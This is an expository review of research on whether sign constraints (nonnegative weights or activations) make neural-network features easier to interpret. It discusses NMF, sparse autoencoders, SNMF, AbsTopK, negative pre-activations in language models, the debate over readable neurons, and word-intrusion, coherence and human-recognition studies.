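Norrenbrock and colleagues write that Q-SENN's negative reasoning "significantly hinders interpretability", but none of the scores in their comparison measures that effect directly. Cancellation is also much less of a problem with the five weights here than in a unit with hundreds, because a reader can add up five contributions.

Norrenbrock and colleagues had earlier given an example of a negative weight that is easy to read. A dog class might have a weight of 1 on "four-legged" and −1 on "feline". A dog then scores 1, and a cat, which has both features, scores 1 − 1 = 0. If an explanation left out the negative weight, a reader would wrongly expect every cat to score 1. For a detector with a single output, the reader would also expect the network to classify cats as dogs.

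Leaving the negative weight out of the explanation can be harmless when classes compete. If there is also a cat class with weights of 1 on both features, a cat scores 2 for that class, which is higher than its dog score with or without the negative weight. The explanation then gives the right decision but the wrong dog score.

Replacing a negative weight with positive ones can make an explanation much longer. Suppose the data contain twenty kinds of four-legged animal and a unit should respond to all of them except cats. Describing the unit as "four-legged and not feline" takes two weights, while listing the other animals takes nineteen. The network could learn a "not feline" feature and give it a positive weight, but the explanation would still contain a negation, now in the feature's name.

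Sometimes a positive feature works just as well. QPM represents the Rottweiler and the Doberman with four shared features and one that differs, located on the head. A reader can infer that the model may confuse the two breeds when the head is out of view, and Norrenbrock and colleagues show such an image of a Doberman, which the model labelled a Rottweiler.

A negative weight means "not if this is present" only when the unit it comes from can't have a negative activation. Many nodes in sparse transformers can. One of Drori's nodes is positive after a female name and negative after a male one, and its outgoing weight to the word "him" is negative. A male name raises the score for "him" because the two minus signs cancel. Reversing the sign of the node and of every weight attached to it would leave the model's predictions unchanged, so readers can't interpret the minus sign on the outgoing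 weight without knowing what a positive activation stands for.

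## Sign constraints on activations in modern networks

Most researchers who work on large models allow negative weights but require feature activations to be nonnegative. Some impose this constraint while training the network, others when they decompose a trained network's activations into features. Under this constraint, a negative weight can only lower a unit's total, but positive and negative contributions to that total can still cancel.

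### When separate units cost less

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, give a theory of why nonnegative activations might lead each unit to represent a single factor, meaning one of the quantities that vary in the data, such as an object's size. In the simplest version, one set of weights turns the factors e into activations h, and a second set recovers the factors from the activations. The network minimises

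$$\langle\|h\|^2\rangle+\lambda\big(\|W_{\text{in}}\|^2+\|W_{\text{out}}\|^2\big)\quad\text{with}\quad h=W_{\text{in}}e+b\ge 0,\quad e=W_{\text{out}}h+c$$

The first term penalizes energy, measured as the average squared activation. The second penalizes large weights. Without it, the network could make every activation tiny and compensate with huge outgoing weights.

Suppose there are two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, each equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. The network could give each factor its own unit, with activations e₁ + 1 and e₂ + 1, where the bias of 1 is just large enough to keep the activations from going negative. Or it could use the mixtures (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2, which carry the same information and need weights of the same total size. But each mixture can fall as low as −√2, so it needs a bias of √2. The average squared activation is then 2.33 per unit,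 compared with 1.33 for the separate units. If activations could be negative, neither arrangement would need a bias and both would average 0.33, so keeping activations small would not favor either one.

Whittington and colleagues proved their result for independent factors. Dorrell and colleagues (2025), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, found the exact conditions for the linear case and showed that independence isn't necessary. The factors need only be "sufficiently spread", which depends on which extreme values occur together. The example shows why:

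| Combinations of e₁ and e₂ that occur | Cost per separate unit | Cost per mixed unit |
|---|---|---|
| All of them, equally often | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| Only those whose absolute sizes add up to at most 1, equally often | 1.17 | 0.67 |

In the second row, the factors are still uncorrelated but never reach their extremes together. A mixture never falls below −0.71, so it needs a smaller bias than a separate unit does, which makes mixing more efficient. Depending on the data, nonnegative activations can therefore favour mixed units.

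The theory gives little support to nonnegative weights. It penalizes the units −e₁ + 1 and e₁ + 1 equally, so it gives no reason to expect positive weights even when the network separates the factors. A unit that represents one factor, such as overall brightness, may also depend on every input. The theory helps explain why a unit might be easy to name, but it doesn't predict parts-like features.

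The biases in this example may also hurt training. *Rethinking Activation Functions* (Liu, 2026) studies the non-zero average output of functions such as ReLU and the sigmoid, whose outputs are mostly or always positive. In controlled models, this average sped up learning at first, but reducing it led to a lower final loss. Larger vision and language models showed a similar pattern. A network with nonnegative activations could thus be easier to read but somewhat worse at its task.

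### Nonnegative contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. It makes two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping and recolouring it, and the network learns to give both copies similar lists of activations and to give different photographs dissimilar ones. Similarity is measured by the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries.

An objective that depends only on inner products has the same rotational ambiguity as PCA's equation. If the rows of F are the activation lists, then for any rotation R,

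$$(FR)(FR)^{T}=FF^{T}$$

In *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, Yifei Wang and colleagues (2024) remove most of this freedom by passing the network's final outputs through a function such as ReLU. For one common version of the objective, training then amounts to symmetric NMF, which approximates a table of similarities by FFᵀ, where F has no negative entries. They also prove that the features are unique under certain conditions.

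Nonnegativity makes these activations sparse because no negative product can offset a positive one. If two photographs should have an inner product of zero, their lists can't both be positive in the same place. Unrelated photographs must therefore activate different features. The method gave sparser and better separated features than ordinary contrastive learning. It also did better when the researchers kept only selected features and when they used the features for classification.

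All the weights inside these networks can be positive or negative, so a rule on the output alone can produce features that match groups of similar images. But the rule makes activations sparse as well as nonnegative, and the comparison doesn't show which property helps. A feature can also match a group of images without making it easy to see which pixels it uses.

### The nonnegative code of a sparse autoencoder

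Sparse autoencoders apply a similar rule to a network that somebody has already trained. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used them on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. For each token, they took the list of activations x from the middle of the model and computed

$$f_i=\text{ReLU}(W^{\text{enc}}_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat{x}=b^{\text{dec}}+\sum_i f_i\,W^{\text{dec}}_i$$

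Each f is the activation of one feature and can't be negative. Each feature also has a direction, the list of decoder weights that it adds to the reconstruction, and these weights can have either sign. The loss is

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\|W^{\text{dec}}_i\|$$

averaged over tokens. The second term penalises features for being active. It includes the length of each feature's direction because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

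Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, and another responds to discussions of brain science. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of the features in the smallest autoencoder and 65% in the largest never became active.

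Part of the case for such features was that neurons, the model's own hidden units, seemed so unreadable. In a 2023 study of a small one-layer language model, Anthropic researchers scored neurons and sparse-autoencoder features for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

A difference in sign can't explain that gap. The small model's neurons used ReLU, so their activations were nonnegative like those of the features, yet most of the neurons were unreadable. Both the neurons and the features had signed weights. The autoencoder differed in having more features than there were neurons and in penalising the features' activity.

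The features also don't add up to the model's activations the way NMF's parts add up to a face. Their directions contain negative numbers, so two active features can cancel at some positions in the list. The set of features also isn't unique in practice. According to Barez and colleagues, the method's known failures include duplicate features and features that change when training starts from different random values.

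### Factorizing the activations of neurons

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, build features out of a model's own neurons. NMF doesn't suit these neurons because their activations are often negative. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (SNMF) uses the same equation but constrains only the scores:

$$A\approx ZY,\qquad Y\ge 0$$

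The table A has one row per neuron and one column per token. Each column of Z is a feature, a combination of neurons with weights of either sign. Y contains the strength of each feature at each token. To name a feature, one can find the tokens where its strength is largest and read the text around them.

The procedure starts from random numbers and alternates between two updates. With Y fixed, the best Z has an exact least-squares solution. With Z fixed, each score is multiplied by a nonnegative ratio, much as in Lee and Seung's updates:

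$$Y\leftarrow Y\odot\sqrt{\frac{(Z^{T}A)^{+}+(Z^{T}Z)^{-}Y}{(Z^{T}A)^{-}+(Z^{T}Z)^{+}Y}}$$

Here M⁺ contains the positive entries of a table M, and M⁻ contains the absolute values of its negative entries, with zeros elsewhere in both. The multiplication ⊙, the division and the square root apply entry by entry. The method also keeps only the small percentage of entries in each feature with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero.

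This last step matters because SNMF constrains the features less than NMF does. If the data contain only the four-pixel images A = (1, 1, 0, 0) and B = (0, 0, 1, 1), then A and B are the only possible pair of features in NMF. In SNMF, A and B − A = (−1, −1, 1, 1) fit equally well, since B = A + (B − A) and no score is negative. The feature B − A cancels A and has four non-zero entries, so a rule that allows only two per feature excludes it.

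Shafran and colleagues tested the features on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. A language model described each feature from the text that activated it, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. The score was the logarithm of the ratio of the feature's average match with the fitting sentences to its average match with the neutral ones, so a positive score means the feature matched the fitting sentences better. More than 75% of the features scored above zero. The features did about as well as those from large public sparse autoencoders, and better than those from an autoencoder trained on the same data with the same number of features.

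In the second test, they amplified a feature while the model continued the words "I think that". A language model judged whether the continuation expressed the concept and whether it was fluent. SNMF did better than the sparse autoencoders in every layer tested. It often matched or beat a supervised method, which finds a concept's direction by comparing average activations for 72 sentences about the concept with those for 72 neutral sentences. The researchers tried each feature with both signs and kept the best result, so a feature could succeed even if subtracting it, rather than amplifying it, promoted the concept.

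The scores in SNMF and the activations of a sparse autoencoder are both nonnegative, so comparing them can't show whether nonnegativity helps. A fairer test of the sign constraint would compare SNMF with a factorization that has equally sparse features but allows negative scores. Shafran and colleagues also used no more than 400 features per layer and left open whether the method works with thousands.

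Their study of weekdays is more relevant to weights. In GPT-2, the features for the seven days share a core group of neurons, and each day also has neurons of its own. Amplifying the core group in GPT-2 Large raised the model's scores for all seven names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying Tuesday's own neurons raised the score for "Tuesday" by only 0.5 but lowered the other days' scores by 2.2 to 3.3. These neurons pick out Tuesday mainly by suppressing the alternatives. Nonnegative weights throughout the rest of the model would rule out that suppression, so the neurons would have to raise the score for "Tuesday" by more to pick it out.

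### Concepts with two directions

Some concepts have natural opposites. For example, a network might use one direction to represent grammatical gender, where moving one way means male and moving the other way means female. A feature with a nonnegative activation can represent only one of these. *AbsTopK* (2025) shows that the usual kinds of sparse autoencoder all have this limitation and argues that it splits a single concept into separate, redundant features.

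The proposed alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the activations with the largest absolute values, whatever their sign, and sets the rest to zero. If the activations are 3, −2.5, 1 and −0.2 and two can be kept, AbsTopK keeps 3 and −2.5, while a rule that keeps the largest positive values keeps 3 and 1. In tests on four language models, with seven probing and steering tasks, AbsTopK improved reconstruction, allowed a single feature to represent opposing concepts, and matched or beat the supervised method that compares averages.

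Splitting a two-way concept into two features makes the list of features longer, but it doesn't lengthen the explanation of any single token, because only one of the two is active at a time. Separate "male" and "female" features may even be easier to use than one feature whose sign the reader has to remember. But the reader loses the information that the two are opposites, unless somebody compares their directions.

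With nonnegative weights and inputs, a network likewise needs one unit for each direction, and a later step has to compare the two.

### Negative totals in language models

Most current language models don't use ReLU, which sets negative weighted sums to zero. Many use SiLU, which multiplies a weighted sum by its sigmoid, so −1 becomes −0.27. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, g (the gate) and u, and its activation is SiLU(g) × u.

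| Gate g | Second total u | SiLU(g) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.7 |
| −1 | −4 | −0.27 | 1.1 |

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested whether models use negative gates. (A "pre-activation" is the total before the function is applied.) They set negative gates to zero and left positive ones unchanged. In the table, this changes only the last row, where the activation drops from 1.1 to zero.

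They did this to the neurons whose totals depart furthest from a bell curve. These neurons tend to give very different totals for similar inputs. Changing 2% of the neurons in Llama and Mistral, or 5% in Qwen, doubled perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Changing 1% had as large an effect as changing 20% to 50% of the neurons closest to a bell curve, depending on the model.

The two changes harmed different abilities, even when they raised perplexity equally. Kong and colleagues gave the models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked which sentence each model assigned a higher probability. Accuracy fell sharply when they changed the unusual 1%, but much less when they changed the larger group. On eight tests of reasoning, knowledge and comprehension, Llama's error rate rose by about 4 percentage points when they changed the 1% and 11 when they changed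 the larger group. Changing the 1% also made determiners, auxiliary verbs and punctuation harder to predict, but had little effect on nouns and other verbs.

A reader who looks only at what excites a neuron would therefore miss some of what these models use for grammar. The experiment doesn't show that grammar requires negative totals, because the models had learned to rely on them before the researchers removed them. A model trained with ReLU from the start could learn grammar by other means.

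Nonnegative weights alone wouldn't prevent negative totals in a transformer. Its neurons take their inputs from the residual stream, a list of numbers to which every layer adds its output, and these numbers can have either sign. A weight of 2 on an input of −3 still contributes −6, which can cancel positive contributions from other inputs. To prevent this cancellation, a designer would have to keep the residual stream's values nonnegative too.

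### Are neurons already readable?

In October 2026, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers had been wrong to give up on neurons. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies how networks work internally. The essay treats the positive and negative activations of a neuron as two separate "poles". A neuron adds its activation a times a fixed vector w to the residual stream, and one can always write this as

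$$a\,w=\max(a,0)\,w+\max(-a,0)\,(-w)$$

Both amounts on the right are nonnegative, so separating the poles gives a nonnegative code without retraining, though the weights keep their signs. Hoyer used the same method when he put bright and dark places in separate channels.

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. An automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and warns that the exact share depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job.

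That last judgement can be hard to make. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then grew during training to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might call it polysemantic. Cammarata calls this kind of growth recursive generalization and thinks it accounts for most of the apparent mixing that remains.

The essay's evidence from images suggests that architecture can matter more than sign constraints. InceptionV1, an older image classifier, uses ReLU, yet almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After later architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% were.

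Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed with measurements on another Qwen model, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen groups to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The activations that mattered most were at both extremes, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so discarding the negative ones would have removed important information.

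Tigges and colleagues also tested written descriptions of the neurons. A language model used these descriptions to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since even a much too broad description can rule out most random text. In a harder test, the model used the description to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing a disabled neuron with the simulated values undid 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired. They still found some neurons that were truly polysemantic.

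In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 23, 2026), Shone and Dunlap judge a neuron by both what activates it and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 responds to text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, and only through negative activations. The concept therefore corresponds to −w, and a description based on the neuron's positive activations would miss it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

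They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A distributed representation can thus consist of readable units, even when those units have signed weights.

The readings have some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as trained methods did.

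If these findings hold up, they weaken the case for nonnegative weights in language models. Neurons with thousands of signed weights would already be readable if one separates the two poles and looks at outputs as well as inputs. But nobody in this dispute has trained a comparable model with nonnegative weights, so the results can't show whether the constraint would make neurons clearer. A readable neuron can have unreadable incoming weights, since knowing that it adds "John" doesn't reveal which inputs cancelled inside its two totals.

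Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, individual neurons may well correspond to single features, while the coordinates of the residual stream they read from do not. The neurons' input weights would then apply to coordinates that have no clear meaning on their own, and no sign constraint would give them one.

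Critics question how far the Goodfire results extend. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want to understand networks partly to predict their behaviour in unfamiliar situations, but the measurements depend on the text the researchers chose. A neuron that has one function in that text may have another elsewhere.

The strongest quantitative objection comes from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which measures how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even in the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, the share is about 18%, rather than 7.8%, when it includes a group of neurons active on every token.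 The study doesn't test whether 90% of poles have one job, which inneratom-ai plans to do next.

Both sides could be right, since a model's neurons may each be readable but far too numerous for anyone to follow. Requiring nonnegative weights could make this worse, because some functions need many more units when a network can't subtract.

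## What tests with people and coherence scores show

Some researchers have tested how readable features are by giving outside participants a task with right and wrong answers, or by computing a score meant to track how people judge a word list. Nonnegative features usually do better on these tests than PCA and ordinary word vectors. But hardly any of the studies change only the nonnegativity constraint, and some signed features also do well.

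### Finding the word that does not belong

In a word-intrusion test, a person sees five words in random order and tries to pick out the intruder. Four are the words that activate a feature most, and the intruder is a word that activates it little. The intruder should be easy to spot if the other four words have something in common; otherwise the person has to guess, with a one-in-five chance of being right. Chang and colleagues introduced the test in 2009 for topic models.

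*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) gives the example *naval*, *industrial*, *technological*, *marine*, *identity*, in which *identity* is the intruder. It ranks in the bottom half for this feature but near the top for another, alongside *relationships* and *connections*. Requiring the intruder to rank high for another feature makes it less likely to be an odd word that would stand out in any list.

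Most readers will pick *identity*, but they may not know what the feature stands for. The other four words can all be adjectives, so readers can find the intruder by grammar alone. A correct answer shows that the four words share something the intruder lacks, but not that anyone could name what they share.

### Word vectors with few active features

Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) argue for nonnegativity in *SPINE*, citing studies in which people list the properties of things. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its erratic weather and large bridges, but not that it lacks the Statue of Liberty. People list a few properties that a thing has, so a readable word vector should be sparse and nonnegative. Both requirements apply to activations, because a word vector lists how strongly one word activates each feature.

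Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell combined sparsity and nonnegativity in 2012, using a sparse form of nonnegative matrix factorization on counts of which words occur together. Faruqui and colleagues cite this work as evidence that sparsity makes features easier to interpret, but because the method imposes both properties at once, it can't show which one helped.

The experiment by Faruqui and colleagues comes closer to separating the effect of sparsity from that of nonnegativity. They converted four sets of dense word vectors into longer vectors in which more than 90% of the numbers were zero and the rest could have either sign. From each set, before and after conversion, they took the 25 features that varied most across words, giving 100 test items for each kind of vector. Three judges found the intruder 57% of the time with the dense vectors and 71% with the sparse ones. Sparsity therefore improved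 the score by 14 percentage points without any constraint on sign.

As a step towards vectors of zeros and ones, Faruqui and colleagues also produced sparse vectors with nonnegative activations, but they didn't show these to the judges. Comparing them with the signed sparse vectors would have nearly isolated the effect of requiring nonnegative activations.

Subramanian and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units to reproduce word vectors from GloVe and word2vec, two widely used sets with 300 numbers per word. Each activation z lies between 0 and 1, but the weights can have either sign. One term in the loss adds up z(1 − z), which is zero only when a unit is fully on (1) or fully off (0). For example, a unit at 0.5 for each of four words adds 1 to the loss term, while a unit with the same average that is fully on for two words and off for the other two adds zero.

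They then ran a much larger intrusion test with paid online workers. Three workers answered each item, and the majority answer counted. The table gives the percentage of items answered correctly, with 300 features tested in each cell:

| Starting vectors | Original | Faruqui's sparse method | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23.0 | 28.2 | 68.4 |
| word2vec | 26.1 | 41.8 | 74.8 |

The original vectors did barely better than guessing. Nonnegativity can't explain the gap between the other two columns, because Subramanian and colleagues describe Faruqui's method as nonnegative too. The two methods produce different kinds of sparsity, and they were also tuned differently. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings to maximise an automatic coherence score, whereas Faruqui's recommended settings maximise performance on a word-similarity task. Some of SPINE's advantage may therefore come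 from tuning it for something close to the test.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare. Dense vectors scored 57% with Faruqui's judges and at most 26% with Subramanian's workers. One likely reason is that Faruqui and colleagues tested only the features that varied most.

All three workers picked the same word as the odd one out for 22% of the GloVe items, compared with the 4% expected from random guessing. Yet the majority answer was hardly more accurate than a guess, so agreement among readers is weak evidence that they have understood a feature.

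*Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) applies the test to signed features found by independent component analysis (ICA). ICA chooses axes that make the scores as statistically independent as possible, which resolves the rotational ambiguity of V ≈ WH without restricting sign. Three annotators found these components more interpretable than the original word2vec features. Both ends of each component were tested, but usually only one was readable. Forbidding negative activations might therefore remove little readable information here, but ICA found readable features without forbidding them.

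### Coherence scores for news topics

Intrusion tests are expensive, and *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) adds that they give only a yes-or-no verdict on each feature. Coherence scores replace the judges with counts of how often a feature's top words occur together. One common version, called UMass, adds up

$$\log\frac{D(v_i,v_j)+\varepsilon}{D(v_j)}$$

over all pairs of top words. D(vⱼ) is the number of documents that contain word j, D(vᵢ, vⱼ) is the number that contain both words, and ε is a small number that prevents the logarithm of zero. Higher scores, meaning less negative ones, indicate greater coherence.

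The score depends strongly on ε. Suppose a word appears in 100 articles and another top word appears in 50 of them. The pair contributes about −0.7. If the two never appear together, the pair contributes −4.6 with ε = 1, but −32.2 with ε = 10⁻¹². A list of ten words has 45 pairs. With the smaller ε, one pair that never occurs together lowers the total more than the other 44 combined would if each occurred together half the time.

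In *Exploring Topic Coherence over many models and many topics*, Stevens, Kegelmeyer and colleagues (2012) compared NMF, the topic model LDA, and singular value decomposition (SVD), a signed factorization closely related to PCA, on 92,600 *New York Times* articles from 2003. With ε = 1, NMF and LDA had about the same average coherence, and SVD was consistently worse. With ε = 10⁻¹², SVD fell far below the others, and NMF's average dropped sharply as the number of topics grew. The best tenth of NMF's topics still matched the best tenth of LDA's. So NMF found some very coherent topics along with many poor ones, which the larger ε had hidden.

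SVD's lower scores are evidence in favour of nonnegativity, but they could have other causes. Like PCA, SVD uses the rotation that captures the most variation, and ICA's results suggest that a different rotation might have produced more coherent features. The highest-weighted words also describe only the positive end of an SVD feature.

Coherence scores can also disagree with a reader's judgement. Stevens and colleagues used a second measure, UCI, which counts how often words occur within 20 words of each other in Wikipedia. The low-quality topics they print include an NMF list with *stem*, *trunk*, *fruiting*, *branches*, *currant* and *espalier*. A gardener would recognise the topic, but it scores −12.6. An SVD list with *p.m.*, *system*, *study*, *office*, *political* and *yesterday* is hard to name, yet it scores higher, at −7.0. The gardening words may score badly just because many of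 them are rare. Earlier work had found that both measures match human judgements well, but it had used topics from LDA, which tends to group words that often occur together.

### Diagnoses in psychiatric records

Tran and colleagues used a coherence score to test eNRBM, their version of the nonnegative RBM, on medical records. The data covered 7,578 mental-health patients at Barwon Health who had undergone 17,566 suicide-risk assessments. The inputs for each assessment described the previous 48 months, divided into five intervals, so each diagnosis had five inputs, one for each interval.

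They scored each hidden unit by its ten highest-weighted inputs, using nearly the same formula as UMass with ε = 1. The eNRBM scored −130.88 and an ordinary RBM −173.3. Averaged over the 45 pairs in each list of ten, these scores mean that when one input was present, another from the same list was typically present about 5.5% of the time for the eNRBM and 2.1% for the ordinary RBM. The eNRBM's lists were therefore more coherent, but most of their inputs still rarely occurred together.

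Tran and colleagues also compared each group's top ten with risk factors from an earlier study. On average, 4.4 of the ten matched for the eNRBM and 1.6 for the ordinary RBM. The earlier study was their own and used patients from the same hospital, so this is not an independent check.

The larger problem is that the eNRBM also has a smoothness constraint, which adds a penalty of

$$\gamma_{ij}\sum_k (w_{ik}-w_{jk})^2$$

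for every pair of related inputs i and j, where γ is the strength of the relation. Two inputs count as related if their codes begin with the same two characters, as those for alcohol and tobacco disorders do, or if they represent the same code in consecutive intervals. With γ = 1, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 into the same unit add 0.64 to the penalty, while equal weights add nothing. The constraint therefore pulls related inputs into the same groups, and these are often inputs that occur together anyway.

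Tran and colleagues print the top five inputs for ten groups that predict risk. Three of these lists contain a single diagnosis, such as obesity, repeated in all five intervals. Such lists are coherent and easy to name, but they reflect the smoothness constraint at least as much as the nonnegative weights.

They also tuned the eNRBM partly for high group coherence, and they penalised large biases, which would strengthen any competition among inputs. Without separate results for each constraint, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from nonnegative weights. The constraints didn't make predictions worse. The F-score rose from 0.161 to 0.212 for moderate risk, which was statistically significant, and from 0.347 to 0.359 for high risk, which was not.

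### Matching concepts in images

In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) compared three ways of breaking the activations of an image classifier's last convolutional layer into concepts: NMF, PCA and clustering, which assigns each image region to one typical pattern. They illustrated each concept with five images, highlighting the regions where it was strongest.

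In each trial, a participant saw a new image with one region highlighted and chose which of five concepts the region showed. All five came from the same class, so recognising a dog, for instance, didn't help. Guessing would give 20% correct. The 157 participants were divided among nine groups, and each person answered 15 test questions.

| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
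| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three settings, but it beat clustering significantly only with Inception-V3. Clustering is also nonnegative here, because each typical pattern is an average of nonnegative activations. If sign mattered, one would expect clustering to beat PCA too. Clustering did much better than PCA with both ResNet50 networks, but not significantly better with Inception-V3. PCA may also have been at a disadvantage because participants saw only the positive end of each component. If usually just one end is readable, as with the ICA word components, participants may have seen some of PCA's concepts from the wrong end.

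Participants also described each concept in one or two words. Their descriptions were significantly more alike for NMF concepts than for PCA concepts in the bird setting, but not in the other two, where NMF still made it easier to recognise a concept in a new image.

Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. With ResNet50 on ImageNet, people who saw NMF concepts were right about twice as often as people who saw PCA concepts, but the two groups reported similar confidence (77.7% and 78.3%, respectively). Their ratings of how well they understood the explanations didn't differ significantly either. This is a reason to distrust studies that only ask people whether an explanation is clear.

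Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared NMF features with single neurons in a larger study, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They recruited 481 people for three experiments. A participant saw nine images that strongly excited a neuron or an NMF feature, nine contrasting images, and two new images. The participant then chose which new image matched the first nine, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

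In the first experiment, people were right 83.5% of the time with NMF features and 78.8% with neurons. But some trials were too easy. If all the contrasting images showed monkeys, a participant could reject a new monkey picture without noticing what the nine matching images had in common. So in the second experiment, Colin and colleagues chose contrasting images that showed the same kinds of object as the matching ones. The gap widened, with people right 85.1% of the time with NMF features and 76.2% with neurons. Assuming people guessed whenever they didn't recognise the pattern, they recognised it about 70% of the time with NMF features and 52% with neurons. In a third experiment, on an older network called VGG16, people were right 81.5% of the time with NMF features and 77.1% with neurons.

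This is good evidence that combinations of neurons can be easier to recognise than single neurons, but it is little evidence about whether nonnegativity helps, because both networks use ReLU and so the single neurons' activations were nonnegative too. The study also does not clearly show that sparser features are easier to recognise. People found the NMF features from ResNet50 easier to recognise than those from VGG16, although their weights on neurons were less sparse on average (0.40 against 0.45 on Hoyer's measure). With only two networks, many other differences could explain that result.

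*Evaluating and Interpreting Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, a 2019 thesis, scores NMF features without asking people to interpret them. It uses the image regions where a feature is active to locate and outline objects that several images share. The results were comparable to or better than specialised methods' results, even though the network was trained only on whole-image labels. The features therefore corresponded to real objects and parts, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of nonnegativity.

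### Predicting a classifier's answers

Recognising a feature is easier than using it to predict what a network will do. In *ConSim* (2025), Poché and colleagues tested prediction with language models in place of human participants. They gave a language model some texts, a classifier's predictions for those texts, and an explanation in terms of concepts, then had it predict the classifier's output on new texts. If the explanation helps, the model should predict more accurately with it than without it.

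In tests by Poché and colleagues, explanations based on nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) appeared to be the most interpretable. But NMF needs nonnegative inputs, so the researchers had to fine-tune some of the classifiers to produce nonnegative activations. They attribute the success of NMF and sparse autoencoders to two shared properties, a positive concept space and sparse activations.

ICA, which allows negative numbers as PCA does, complicates this explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that NMF, sparse autoencoders and ICA did better on ConSim than the other methods, while PCA and SVD did worse than the baselines. Standard ICA starts from the same components as PCA, then rescales and rotates them to make the scores independent. The choice of axes can therefore matter a great deal even when the sign rule stays the same. ICA also made word vectors more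 readable in the intrusion test without a sign constraint. Since PCA is the usual signed baseline, comparisons between PCA and NMF probably overstate what nonnegativity contributes.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* also criticises using language models for this test, because a model that can already classify the texts may predict the classifier's answers from the texts alone, without the explanations. Its accuracy then partly measures its prior knowledge, and a person who knows less might need the explanations more or use them differently.

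### Readable features and influential ones

A feature can be easy to name and have little effect on the output. Stevens and colleagues used topics from SVD, NMF and LDA to sort 57,696 articles into nine newspaper sections. SVD was slightly but significantly more accurate than the other two, although its topics were the least coherent. It also best matched people's ratings of how related 353 pairs of words are. SVD's features evidently carried useful information together, even though each was hard to read alone, as one would expect of a distributed representation.

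They also ranked each topic by how often the classifier used it. In all three models, the most coherent topics were not the most informative, and with more than 100 topics, coherence correlated only weakly with usefulness. One likely reason is that narrow topics are easy to name but seldom relevant. One of LDA's most coherent topics includes *wine*, *grapes* and *cabernet*, which would rarely help tell a sports story from a business story. Someone who read only the most coherent topics would miss much of what determined the classifier's answers.

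Zhang and colleagues found a similar conflict. They rebuilt the network's activations from the concepts alone and checked whether its predictions stayed the same. PCA preserved the predictions best, although people found its concepts hardest to recognise. NMF came close but fell further behind as the number of concepts grew.

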